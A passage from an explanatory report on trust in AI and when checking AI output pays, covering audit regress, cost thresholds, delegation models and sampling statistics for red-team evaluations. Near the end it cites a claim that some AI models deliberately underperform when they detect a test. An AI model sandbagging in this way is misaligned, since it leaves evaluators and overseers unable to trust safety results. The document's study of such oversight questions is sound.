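"So who guards the guardians? Trust does," Shapiro writes. When a guardian fails, the usual response is to appoint another to supervise the first, and the public then has to trust the second one too. She compares this to throwing good money after bad.

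Each layer also has drawbacks besides the salaries it requires. Insured firms may become careless, and doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests. Principals hire agents for their judgement because they can't give detailed instructions, but rules that stop agents from abusing their discretion also stop them from using it well. The criminologist Donald Cressey told an accounting conference that controls strict enough to prevent all embezzlement would also prevent most business.

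Shapiro admits that her account is very general. Her argument shows that guardians can fail in the same ways as those they guard, but it doesn't show how often they do. She herself asks why agents with so many opportunities to cheat so rarely take them.

### From the tenant to the regulator

The housing association's arrears system depends on a chain of this kind. Tenants rely on the manager, who relies on the association that chose the system (the *deployer*). The association relies on a software company, which built its product on a large model from an AI developer. The developer tests its own model, which is self-regulation, so it may also let an outside evaluator test it. A government regulator may read the results, and the public has to trust the regulator.

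The tenant wants to know whether the system read her rent account correctly, but everyone in this chain could do their job without finding out. The evaluator tested the model's general abilities, the software company tested its product on sample ledgers, and the association checked that the company had a certificate. Knowles and Richards (2021) point out in *The Sanction of Authority* that a perfectly functional AI component does not guarantee a trustworthy system. A system can also be trustworthy despite a biased component if a careful reviewer compensates for the bias.

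Evaluators also have to choose between access and independence. Shapiro observed that watchdogs who work for the public rarely get inside the organisations they watch, while those the organisation pays can see the records but may lose the contract. An AI evaluator who needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model is in a similar position to the paid watchdog, and one who works without permission can test only what the public can use.

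An honest evaluator may still lack the means to measure everything a model can do. A regulator reading METR's results for the newest models would have learned the minimum a model could do, but not the upper limit of its abilities.

Adding guardians helps only if each one does its own checking. Suppose 100 AI products have a serious fault and the evaluator catches 80 of them. If the regulator runs its own tests and catches 80% of the remaining 20, only four faulty products reach the public. (Four is optimistic, because faults that one tester misses are probably harder for the next to find.) If the regulator only reads the evaluator's reports, all 20 reach the public with both bodies' approval.

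The regress is less worrying where failures are easy to see. When a bridge falls, people don't need a second inspector to tell them that the first may have failed. Likewise, a tenant who gets a letter with the wrong arrears can use her bank statements to show the error. But a claimant who never learns that a system scored him can't report a mistake, so he relies most on the guardians and has the least chance of discovering that they aren't doing their job.

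### Audits of the paperwork

In the 1980s and 1990s, British governments extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, called this the "audit explosion" and described its effects in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. Auditors can't observe every lesson or operation, so they tend to check whether an organisation has a system for controlling its own work and has kept the records to prove it.

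Power thought that organisations respond to audits in one of two ways. Some produce the paperwork in a separate office and leave the real work alone, so the audit reveals little about it. In others, the audit changes the work because staff begin to do whatever leaves a good record. An auditor of the housing association might find an AI policy, a named reviewer and a signature for each of the thirty letters. The records would be in order even if the manager had signed every letter at five to five without opening a file.

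The philosopher Onora O'Neill took up Power's phrase in her Reith Lectures on BBC radio. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) gives examples of what happens when officials choose measures because they are easy to collect. If one examination board sets easier papers, schools have a reason to pick it even if the course is worse. Hospitals can shorten their waiting lists by favouring quick procedures over urgent ones. The police spend so long preparing each case to the required standard that they prepare fewer cases.

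She doesn't think better procedures could remove the need for trust, because every guarantee depends on somebody who might fail to honour it. "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust," she says, but without them people have to trust at some point. She sees no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians.

O'Neill wants people to trust those who deserve it, not simply to trust more. That requires trustworthy conduct and a way to recognise it. Publishing everything doesn't provide this, because more information than anyone can assess may hide a lie as well as secrecy does. People judge well when they can trace a particular claim to its source and question whoever made it. She therefore proposes "intelligent accountability", in which professionals explain what they did to independent people who have enough time and experience to judge it. For the housing association,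 this would mean someone who knows housing law reading a few of the files closely and asking the manager about them. That takes far longer per case than counting signatures, so it would cover far fewer cases.

O'Neill's weakest argument is that the new accountability has failed by its own standard, because reports of mistrust grew as it spread. But she shares Coleman's doubt about such reports, since people tell pollsters that they distrust hospital consultants and then complain when their operations are postponed. If polls can't show that trust has fallen, they can't show that audits damaged it. Her examples of perverse incentives make a better case because they don't depend on polls.

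### Can a machine betray anyone?

Some philosophers think that people can trust those who build and run AI systems but can only rely on the systems themselves. The American political theorist Russell Hardin defined trust as *encapsulated interest*, meaning that one person trusts another when she believes he has reason to treat her interests as part of his own, usually because he wants the relationship to continue. An illustrator can trust her regular printer in this sense because he wants her next order. A chatbot has no business to lose, and although the company that runs it does, it may have millions of customers and hardly notice if she leaves.

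Hardin's definition excludes much more than machines. He doubted that citizens could trust a government in his sense, because they don't know enough about its officials to say whose interests those officials have at heart. They can only expect the government to keep behaving as it has. Under his definition, most of what Giddens and Shapiro describe isn't trust.

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by noting that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". A car owner is disappointed when her car won't start, but a friend who promises her a lift and doesn't come has let her down. *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. It recommends speaking of reliance on AI systems and keeping "trust" for the designers, developers and deployers, who can answer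 for what they did. On this view, people have to check both whether the system works and whether those responsible for it are honest and careful.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, denies that chatbots deserve even the kind of trust a skydiver places in a parachute. He starts with trust between people, which he says requires an informant to at least believe what she says. He borrows the example of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils learn true things, but they would feel betrayed if they discovered she believed none of it. He argues that generative AI can't meet even this condition, because it doesn't understand its own output and therefore can't believe it.

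He thinks trust in objects requires safety, not just a good success rate. An outcome is *safe* in his sense if it could not easily have failed to happen. A parachute that opens 99 times in 100 but nearly jams every time is reliable, but nobody should trust it. He thinks chatbots are like this, because they are usually right but can easily invent a source that looks just like a real one. Someone who believes an answer only because a chatbot gave it therefore doesn't know it is true, even when it is, but can come to know it by checking it independently.

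Pritchard's standard suits knowledge better than action. He says that relying on something is appropriate only if the outcome is safe, but by Coleman's rule the illustrator does well to use a chatbot that is right nine times in ten when little is at stake. Her choice can be reasonable even if she doesn't know that the chatbot will be right. Pritchard's claim that generative AI understands nothing is also open to dispute, as he acknowledges in a note. He bases it partly on the fact that tiny changes to an image can lead a system to misdescribe it, but the paper he cites for this is from 2019, before today's chatbots existed.

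The security specialist Bruce Schneier is more concerned with who gains when people confuse persons and machines. His *AI and Trust* (2023) separates interpersonal trust, which rests on morals and reputation, from social trust, which rests on laws and security technology. Someone who wants a package taken across town can ask a friend or pay the post office. Both may deliver it, but the post office does so as a service, however its staff feel about the sender.

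People often mistake companies for friends, and Schneier expects them to do so even more with AI because it talks like a person. He points out that this humanlike style is a design choice, since a company could make its assistant as impersonal as a search engine. The mistake is profitable for the owners of such systems, which he calls "double agents". When a chatbot recommends a hotel, it may have found the best one, or its owner may be taking a commission, and the friendly conversation helps to hide the difference.

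An illustrator who asks a chatbot to explain her contract could get a wrong answer for different reasons. If the chatbot misread the clause about her drawings, it disappointed her, but if its maker had taken money from publishers to describe bad terms as standard, the maker betrayed her. The reply could be identical in both cases, so checking it against the contract would reveal the error but not the reason for it, which somebody would have to look for in the company's accounts.

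Schneier wants governments to regulate the organisations that control AI, and to impose duties on them like those doctors and lawyers owe the people they serve. He criticises lawmakers for regulating the AI instead of the people behind it. The distinction is less sharp than he suggests, because in practice some company has to follow any rule about how an AI system must behave.

Other writers start from the fact that people do trust systems, whatever philosophers recommend. Giddens says of money that people trust the money itself, and not only or mainly those who hand it over. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, set out to measure trust and distrust in generative AI across 197,618 Reddit posts, using a sample labelled by crowd workers. Pritchard grants that users often treat a chatbot as they would a knowledgeable person. If they do, calling this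 a category mistake won't help us predict what they will believe or when they will stop trusting the chatbot.

Specifying why the question is being asked resolves much of this dispute. A researcher explaining why people act on AI outputs has to describe what people actually trust, including things that can't deserve trust. A tenant who wants an apology and a corrected letter has to seek them from a person or an organisation, because the software can't owe her either one.

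### People who never chose to use it

Knowles and Richards think most arguments about trusting AI describe the public badly, because these arguments assume a user who has picked a system and can stop using it. Most people are affected mainly by other people's use of AI, often without knowing it. They couldn't assess every system that affects them even if they had the training, because there are too many.

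Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can only trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the whole arrangement of rules and enforcement around AI, not the companies that make it. Drawing on Giddens, they say that trust in an institution needs three things to fit together: recognisable signs of what trustworthy AI is, norms that people can see being upheld, and somebody with the power to punish those who break them. They think people distrust AI mainly because these are missing, not because they don't understand how AI works.

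They therefore want developers to document their systems for expert auditors, who could compare each system with earlier decisions, much as judges use precedents. They advise against trying to win public trust by explaining the inner workings of AI, because such explanations imply that ordinary people are supposed to do the checking. People should still be able to challenge a system in court, but they mainly need to know that someone has the skill, resources and authority to examine it for them.

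They also want regulators and companies to tell the public when they find and withdraw a harmful system. This seems to conflict with Giddens's remark that professionals protect trust by hiding their mistakes. Both could be right, because a patient who hears that a surgeon made an error may react differently from one who hears that the hospital caught it. But the paper doesn't test its theory. A survey before and after a well-publicised withdrawal would show whether the announcement reassured people or frightened them.

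On this account, the auditors and regulators are the ones who most need checking, which raises Shapiro's regress again. Power's objection also applies, because documentation written for auditors can be perfect even when the system is flawed. Auditors would therefore need to test systems as well as read about them.

McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, think even this picture is too narrow. They borrow from actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats objects and technologies as participants in social life alongside people. They argue that trust arises from interactions across a network that includes politicians, the media, universities and government bodies. A person's trust in a chatbot may depend on what a newspaper or a minister said about it, and on whether she believes such sources. They conclude that policymakers who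 want trustworthy AI must first repair trust in democratic institutions.

This helps explain how public trust in AI could rise or fall while the systems stay the same, so the level of trust is a poor guide to whether they deserve it. It also means that almost everyone who speaks about AI in public needs checking, and a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose whom to check first. The housing association can correct its arrears system this month, but it can't wait for the public to trust politicians again.

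### Distrusting a certified system

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that distrust is sometimes the right response to an AI system, even one that has passed every test. Governments and companies, by contrast, often treat public distrust of AI as a problem to solve. The paper's example is a health insurer that uses an AI system, certified by independent agencies, to predict customers' future illnesses and raises their premiums accordingly. A customer may still reasonably distrust the system because the insurer makes more money if the system overestimates her risk, because she can't see how it reached her score, or because she thinks no machine should make such a decision.

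A certificate can address only some of these reasons. Better testing might show that the scores are accurate, but it wouldn't change what the insurer gains from high scores. It also wouldn't answer someone who objects to pricing illness this way at all.

In Luhmann's terms, the insurer takes a risk and the customer only faces a danger. Paaßen and colleagues therefore think it makes little sense to ask her for trust, but she can still criticise the system and the company that uses it.

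It is harder to say what makes distrust healthy. Paaßen and colleagues admit that no definition from psychology fits what they mean by "healthy distrust", and that they chose the phrase partly to counter the habit of praising trust. They also cite the psychologist Ruth Mayo, who calls a distrustful mindset a "double-edged sword" because it leads people to reject true information as well as false. In the insurance example, they say the customer's distrust is justified even if the company has never overcharged anyone. The customer then has reasonable grounds to question the company, but weaker grounds to disbelieve its answers.

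An inspector who took this view would first ask why the insurer uses the system and what the insurer does with the scores. She would also ask who profits when a score is too high, and whether a customer who objects can reach someone with the authority to change the premium. She could learn most of this without examining the software.

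## When is it worth paying to check an output?

A check is worth paying for when, on average, it prevents more loss than it costs. Take an accounts department that uses an AI system to enter suppliers' invoices, and has to decide whether a clerk should compare each entry with the original. The answer depends on four numbers: the share of entries that are wrong (*q*), the chance that the clerk catches a wrong one (*s*), the loss if it goes through (*L*) and the cost of the check (*k*). A check prevents an average loss of *q* × *s* × *L*, so the department should check when

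*q* × *s* × *L* > *k*

Dividing both sides by *s* × *L* gives the error rate above which checking pays:

*q* > *k* / (*s* × *L*)

Suppose a check costs $10, a wrong entry costs the department $500, and the clerk catches 80% of wrong entries. A check is then worth paying for if the chance that an entry is wrong is above 10 / (0.8 × 500), or 2.5%. This differs from Coleman's rule, which compares trusting with walking away, because the department will pay its invoices either way and only has to choose whether to check them first.

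### A better system can let more errors through

If the system gets 5% of entries wrong, a $10 check prevents an average loss of $20. The department checks every entry, but the clerk misses a fifth of the errors, so 1% of entries go through wrong. Then the department buys a better system that gets 2% wrong. A check now prevents an average loss of $8, which is less than it costs, so the department stops checking and 2% of entries go through wrong, twice as many as before.

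| Error rate | Loss a check prevents | Does the department check? | Errors that get through | Average cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40 | Yes | 2% | $20 |
| 5% | $20 | Yes | 1% | $15 |
| 3% | $12 | Yes | 0.6% | $13 |
| 2% | $8 | No | 2% | $10 |
| 1% | $4 | No | 1% | $5 |

The last column adds the cost of checking to the losses from errors that get through. The department made a reasonable choice, because its costs fell from $15 to $10 an invoice. But the $500 may leave out what an error costs other people. A small supplier who goes unpaid for two months is worse off if the department stops checking. Without checking, the upgrade helps her only if the system's error rate falls below 1%.

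This calculation assumes that correcting a caught error is free. If correcting one takes $100 of the clerk's time, catching it saves only $400, and the threshold rises to about 3.1%. With a system that gets 3% wrong, the department would then stop checking, and five times as many errors would get through.

It also assumes that the clerk catches the same share of errors however rare they are. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. If the clerk's catch rate falls to 60% when only 3% of entries are wrong, a check prevents an average loss of $9 and is no longer worth its cost. *Flow-by-Flow* also warns against looking at rates alone. If a review agency halves its error rate while applications triple, it makes 50% more harmful approvals.

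A check is worthless if nobody would act on the result. If the housing manager's director orders her to send the letters whatever she finds, she gains nothing by checking them first. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether AI models recognise such cases when they work with an unreliable partner. In one task, testing a source cost 0.30 units and would reduce the team's expected later losses by only 0.046. Six of the seven models bought the test anyway. In the tasks where the best choice was not to test, the models bought a total of 108 tests, 61 of which would have been useless even if they were free.

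If more items pass this test than an office has time to check, checking one means leaving another unchecked, so the office should start with the items where a minute of checking prevents the most loss.

### Looking harder or less hard

The department in the example either buys a full check or does nothing, but a person reading a report can also decide how long to look. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out what a sensible reviewer would do in that case and reaches a different conclusion about better AI.

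Lijo assumes that searching has diminishing returns. If an error is present, the reviewer needs *κ* minutes on average to find it, and every further *κ* minutes of looking cuts the chance of having missed it by the same proportion. An error that gets through costs *c* minutes of somebody's time later, and one that the reviewer catches costs *R* minutes to repair. The reviewer should stop when another minute of looking would save less than a minute later. That happens when the chance that an undiscovered error remains has fallen to

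*q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

The AI's error rate does not appear in this formula. With Lijo's example of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with one that gets through, *q*† is about 0.85%. If the AI gets 10% of reports wrong, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes checking. If it gets 2% wrong, about 4 minutes is enough. In both cases 0.85% of reports go out with an error. A better AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the share of finished reports with errors until its own error rate falls below 0.85% and the reviewer stops checking.

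So the rise in errors in the invoice example depends on checks being all or nothing. Lijo ran an experiment that offers some evidence on whether reviewers check this way, though the reviewers were AI models, not people. An AI reviewer received short financial briefs containing nine figures and could look up each figure in the company's accounts. Lijo told it to count a lookup as 3 minutes and an uncaught error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. In 96% of the reviews where Lijo stated the true error rate, the reviewer looked up either no figures or all nine. At a stated error rate of 2% it usually checked nothing, and from 10% upwards it always checked everything. It behaved like the accounts department in the invoice example, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the errors.

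Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of briefs were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure after review, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Based on the times given in its instructions, the false belief cut checking by 21 minutes per brief but added 135 minutes later. The reviewer was one model doing the arithmetic its instructions called for, so we can't infer from this result how a tired accountant would behave.

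Lijo's formulas also give the time a reviewer loses by misjudging the AI's accuracy. With *κ* at 5 minutes and an AI that often errs, a reviewer who thinks it ten times more accurate than it is loses a net 33.5 minutes per report. One who thinks it ten times less accurate loses about 7. The first loss is larger because checking too little occasionally wastes ten hours, while checking too much wastes a few minutes each time.

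### When the worker decides and the institution pays

In most organisations an employee decides how carefully to check, and the employer bears most of the loss from a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this with a worker who chooses how much of her work to hand to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking it. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand, so correction also takes effort.

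With the paper's default numbers, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI gets it right 65% of the time. She gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The institution gains 14 and loses 12, and it bears 30% of the cost of her effort. Workers with a higher *β* need less effort to work by hand, and workers with a higher *α* are better at finding the AI's errors.

At *β* = 0.5, doing a task by hand costs the worker 2.5 units of effort. Using the AI costs nothing. If she works by hand, the results are

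worker: 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2

institution: 0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75

If she hands the task to the AI and doesn't check, they are

worker: 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1

institution: 0.65 × 14 − 0.35 × 12 = 4.9

She gains 1.1 because the effort she saves is worth more to her than what she loses from the extra failures, while the institution loses 1.85. She knows exactly how often the AI fails and isn't lazier than anyone else.

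She could still check, but a weak checker has little reason to. Finding an error gives her a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success, which is worth 14 units to her, but she must spend 2.5 units redoing the task, so her average gain is 8. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so a check that caught every error would be worth 2.8 units per task. In the model, the first small amount of effort catches errors at a rate of 2*α* per unit. Each unit of effort at that rate gains her 5.6*α*, which exceeds the 1 unit she puts in only if *α* is above about 0.18. Below that, she hands all her work to the AI and checks none of it.

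The same calculation gives a very different threshold for the institution, which would want the worker to start checking at an *α* of about 0.02 once she has delegated a task. This is because catching an error is worth 18.75 to the institution, and it bears only 0.3 of each unit of her effort. Even if she checks, it might prefer that she not use the AI. If a worker with an *α* of 0.15 checked as hard as she could, the institution would get about 6.1, compared with 6.75 when she works by hand.

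She begins to check when her *α* rises above 0.18, but only a little at first. The institution doesn't get back to 6.75 until her *α* reaches about 0.37. At the maximum *α* of 1, it gets about 8.5 and she gets about 4, both much more than without AI. The software therefore makes good checkers more valuable to their employer and poor ones less valuable.

#### Why behaviour jumps

Each task the worker delegates changes her utility by the same amount. If delegating one task makes her better off, she does best by delegating all of them. A tiny change in her abilities can therefore move her from doing every task by hand to delegating them all.

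For a weak checker, delegating a task saves 5 × (1 − *β*) units of effort. It also lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which reduces her payoff by 1.4 units. The saving equals the loss at *β* = 0.72. A worker with a *β* of 0.73 does all her own work, and the institution gets about 7.1 per task. At 0.71, she delegates everything without checking it, and the institution gets 4.9. Her employer would see a sudden, large drop in quality even though her skills had barely changed.

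Raising the AI's success rate from 65% to 70% moves this balance point from 0.72 to 0.86. A weak checker with a *β* of 0.8 used to work by hand, which was worth 7.2 to the institution, but now delegates everything, which is worth 6.2. As in the invoice example, a better system leads to worse results. The accounts department saved money when it stopped checking, but here the saving goes to the worker.

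Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the thresholds easy to see, and the units don't stand for money. The sharp jump also depends on assuming that every delegated task is worth the same to the worker. When they add a small penalty that grows as she delegates more, her delegation changes gradually instead, though some workers still delegate more than is good for the institution.

Data from one clinician in a study of chest X-rays illustrate how to fit the model. The clinician diagnosed 17 of 38 cases entirely correctly alone and 15 with the AI's help, but took about a third less time with the AI. The model would lead us to expect faster and slightly less accurate diagnoses, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

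An employer who can observe checking could pay for it. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, a worker with a *β* of 0.5 starts checking at an *α* of about 0.14 instead of 0.18. But checking is hard to observe. Power's auditors would have found a signature on each of the housing manager's thirty letters, but paying for signatures would reward signing even without checking.

### Not knowing where the errors are

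In most users' experience, an AI's error rate varies between tasks, though this section has so far treated it as constant. The same chatbot may summarise one contract perfectly and invent a clause in the next. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans studies the harm from this unevenness by imagining all possible tasks laid out along a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from each known answer to the next. Its answers are therefore good near a known point and worst in the middle of a long gap, but users can't see where the known points are.

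He compares the AI to a bridge on pylons, with spans of 2 metres and 8 metres in turn. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the journey on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If the engineer considers anything over 6 metres unsafe, her average would wrongly reassure her. Similarly, users meet an AI's weak areas more often than a test that weights every area equally would suggest. When the known points fall at random, the average task sits in a gap twice as long as the average gap.

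Doubling the number of pylons would shrink the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, but the walker would still spend 80% of her time on the long ones. Gans uses this to explain why AI systems can improve steadily on tests and still surprise people. Errors become smaller everywhere but stay uneven unless the developer deliberately fills the longest gaps.

A user who can't tell good answers from bad has to accept or reject the AI as a whole. Gans calls this blind adoption. In his model, the average squared error is 1/(3*λ*), where *λ* is the number of known points per unit of length. A blind user adopts the AI only if this error is no more than she can tolerate. If it is even slightly more, she gives up all the good answers along with the bad. Otherwise, she uses the AI for everything and accepts bad answers on tasks she should have done some other way. The *cost of blindness* is how much better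 off she would be if she could see how reliable each answer was.

Users lose the most from not knowing how reliable each answer is when the AI is of middling or poor quality. If using the AI without this information only just breaks even, Gans's formulas imply that a user who had it would use the AI for about three tasks in five. She would get about a third of the benefit of a flawless system, while a user without the information would gain nothing.

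Checking costs less when the department can tell which invoices are likely to be wrong. Suppose 80% of its invoices are routine and the system gets 0.5% of them wrong, while the other 20% have odd layouts and the system gets 11% of them wrong. The overall error rate is 2.6%, just above the threshold for checking. If the department knows only the overall rate, it checks every invoice, at an average cost of $12.60 per invoice, including the cost of errors the clerk misses. If it can pick out the odd layouts, it checks only those, and the average cost falls to $6.20. It should be willing to pay up to $6.40 per invoice to identify the odd layouts. Checking only those lets a few more errors through (0.84% of all invoices instead of 0.52%), because the clerk no longer catches the rare mistakes on routine invoices.

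*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) estimated how much less a reviewer has to check when AI models indicate how confident they are in each answer. Four models did six kinds of document work from financial services, and the study calculated how much of it a reviewer would have to inspect to keep errors to 1% of the items. If a model gave no indication of its confidence, the reviewer couldn't tell which items to check first and had to inspect all of them. When the models had to cite a source for each answer and state their confidence, the reviewer could start with the least confident answers and skip about half of the total. Errors stayed within the limit in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

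The 100% figure is partly a matter of definition. The models made no mistakes when extracting fixed items such as fees from fund documents, and a reviewer who knew that could have skipped those items without seeing the models' stated confidence. When the models summarised long company filings, their stated confidence was hardly better than a coin toss at separating right answers from wrong ones. A department should therefore test a confidence score on its own documents before using it to decide what to skip.

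Many users have no such score and have to learn from experience where an AI is reliable. Gans expects this learning to be slow when tasks vary in many ways. Users may also miss improvements, because an AI can get better at tasks they have learned to avoid.

### Why unchecked trust doesn't correct itself

People learn from an AI's errors only if they discover them. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) includes this in a simulation of 400 people who face a series of tasks. For each task, they can work alone, accept the AI's answer or check it. Those who check learn whether the answer was right, while those who accept it unchecked get only a weak impression, which tends to be too favourable because wrong answers often look right.

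The invoice example shows how this can sustain a false belief. Suppose the system gets 5% of entries wrong, but only one wrong entry in five leads a supplier to complain. A department that never checks hears about errors in only 1% of its invoices and concludes that checking wouldn't pay, since 1% is below the threshold. In fact it is losing $25 an invoice when it could be spending $15, and its records will keep showing a 1% error rate as long as it doesn't check. Such a belief lasts longest where errors are hard to notice, as with a fraud score that the claimant never hears about.

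Unjustified distrust is easier to correct than unjustified trust, provided the person still uses the system. A department that wrongly expects errors in 10% of outputs will check everything, and can reconsider after a few weeks, when its clerk has found far fewer. A person who refuses to use the AI gets no such evidence, like Gans's users who avoid the tasks at which it once failed.

In the simulation, this one-sided learning had a modest effect by itself. With a poor AI, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 ended at 0.534 when people didn't see its errors and 0.497 when checking revealed them. Watching others had a much larger effect. Biswas made accepting answers unchecked more attractive as more of a person's neighbours did it. As this social influence rose from zero to its strongest setting, the share of choices in which people checked fell from 29% to 0.2%. Each person who stopped checking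 made stopping look more normal and left fewer people who knew how often the AI was wrong.

Biswas also compared remedies. In a simulated population that checked only 4% of the time, making checks easier raised the rate to 12%, while letting people see when others checked raised it to 100%. Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checks easier. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the simulation gave visible checking more than three times the influence of visible acceptance. When that influence was weaker, checking recovered only partly. Biswas's sensitivity analysis also found that, where people relied on the AI too much, how hard it was to check affected their over-reliance more than any other factor.

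The simulation uses invented numbers, so it can show that such a collapse could happen but not how likely one is. A firm could easily test its practical suggestion by displaying on each AI-written report who checked it and what they found, then seeing whether colleagues check more.

### Checking a sample

An organisation can keep learning about an AI's errors by checking a random sample of its outputs. If people choose what to check, they tend to pick outputs that look suspicious and miss the errors that mislead them because they look correct.

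Suppose an office checks *n* randomly chosen outputs and finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of a clean result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*

By the statistical rule of three, if the office finds no errors in 300 checks, it can take 1% as an upper bound on the error rate with 95% confidence. If the rate were 1% or more, the office would have had at most a 5% chance of finding no errors. A single error would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

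Once the volume of work is large, the sample doesn't need to grow with it, so 300 random checks give the same bound whether the office handles ten thousand outputs a month or ten million. The review office from the first example could finish them in less than four days. Sampling scales better than any other way of coping with limited checking capacity, but it only measures the errors in unchecked outputs and doesn't remove them.

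Lijo uses the rule to work out when a reviewer may stop checking everything. The number of clean checks the reviewer needs is about 3 divided by the threshold, so a threshold of 2.5% requires 120. This assumes that a check finds every error. The clerk in the accounts department misses a fifth of errors, so some of the entries he marks clean are wrong, and he would need about 150 clean checks.

The department should keep sampling after that. At an error rate of 2%, each $10 check prevents an average loss of $8, so 300 checks cost a net $600. But the department would notice if a system update raised the error rate to 5%, because the clerk would expect to find about 12 errors in the sample instead of about 5. If nobody noticed, the department would lose an avoidable $10 per invoice, or $100,000 over ten thousand invoices.

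#### Rare disasters

A sample with no errors is much less reassuring when the possible errors are rare and very damaging. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) gives an example from its experiment on how AI models respond when a tool occasionally fails. If a tool fails once in a thousand uses, a run of 50 uses will contain no failures 95% of the time. The experiment included 90 runs of this length at its three lowest failure rates, and the researchers saw no failures in any of them, even though the tool could have failed at any time.

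Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests in which evaluators try to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without harmful behaviour, which is feasible for published tests. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 such trials.

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model behaves harmfully once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000. If she runs a well-known set of 520 test requests and sees no harm, the probability she gives the worse rate should fall only from 50% to 44%. If the worse rate were once in 100, the same result would be strong evidence against it. Kaur therefore rejects the view that such tests are worthless, and argues that developers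 should state which harm rates a test was large enough to detect.

High stakes make this harder because they lower the error rate at which checking pays. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 would lead the system to send $10 million to a fraudster. A sample of 300 invoices has a 97% chance of containing none of these, so the department would probably see a clean result. Yet a $10 check on every invoice would prevent an average loss of $800 per invoice. With $10 million at stake, checking pays if the error rate is above about one in 800,000, and the department would need about 3 million clean checks to show that the system was below that rate.

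Even these figures hold only if the checks are independent and the sample resembles future work. Three hundred invoices from the same supplier may all be right for the same reason. Checks on last month's version of a system are weak evidence about this month's. Kaur also notes that some AI models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test.

For rare disasters, an organisation can often do more by limiting the damage one output can cause than by checking more outputs. If the department stops the system from releasing more than $10,000 without a person's approval, the largest loss from an unapproved payment falls by a factor of a thousand, and the number of clean checks the department needs falls from 3 million to 3,000.

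## What happens if producing gets cheaper faster than checking?

The accounts department could work out which invoices to check because a check always cost $10. But if AI keeps making work cheaper to produce, there will be much more of it to check, and firms will give AI tasks that nobody on their staff can check cheaply. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model such an economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). They argue that how much people can check will then limit how much useful work gets done.

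### Two costs and four kinds of work

The model gives every task two costs. The first is the cost of having AI do it:

cost to automate = complexity ÷ (computing power × recorded knowledge)

Recorded knowledge includes public material, such as scientific papers, and private material, such as a company's logs. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating each task.

The second is the cost of having a person check the result:

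cost to check = expert's wage × time until the outcome appears ÷ expert's experience

A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because whoever approved the work remains responsible for it in the meantime. Experience lowers this cost because experts can often foresee how something will turn out.

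A firm automates a task when that costs less than paying a person to do it. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its checking budget, the most it is willing to spend on a check. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. The table shows how an imaginary firm's 100 tasks might fall into these zones before and after AI gets cheaper.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example | Tasks before | Tasks after |
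|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Matching payments to invoices | 40 | 45 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a huge program that passes its tests but may hide a security flaw | 20 | 35 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a boiler | 10 | 5 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing which start-up to back | 30 | 15 |

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In the example, it grows from 10 percentage points (60 − 50) to 30 (80 − 50). The *verifiable share*, the share of tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to check, also grows, from 40% to 45%. So the firm gets more checked work from its AI, but its unchecked work grows faster.

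The gap can understate the problem, as the paper acknowledges. At the start, the firm can't afford to check 20 of its automated tasks, but the gap is only 10 points because the ten artisan tasks offset half of them. The size of the runaway risk zone is a better measure.

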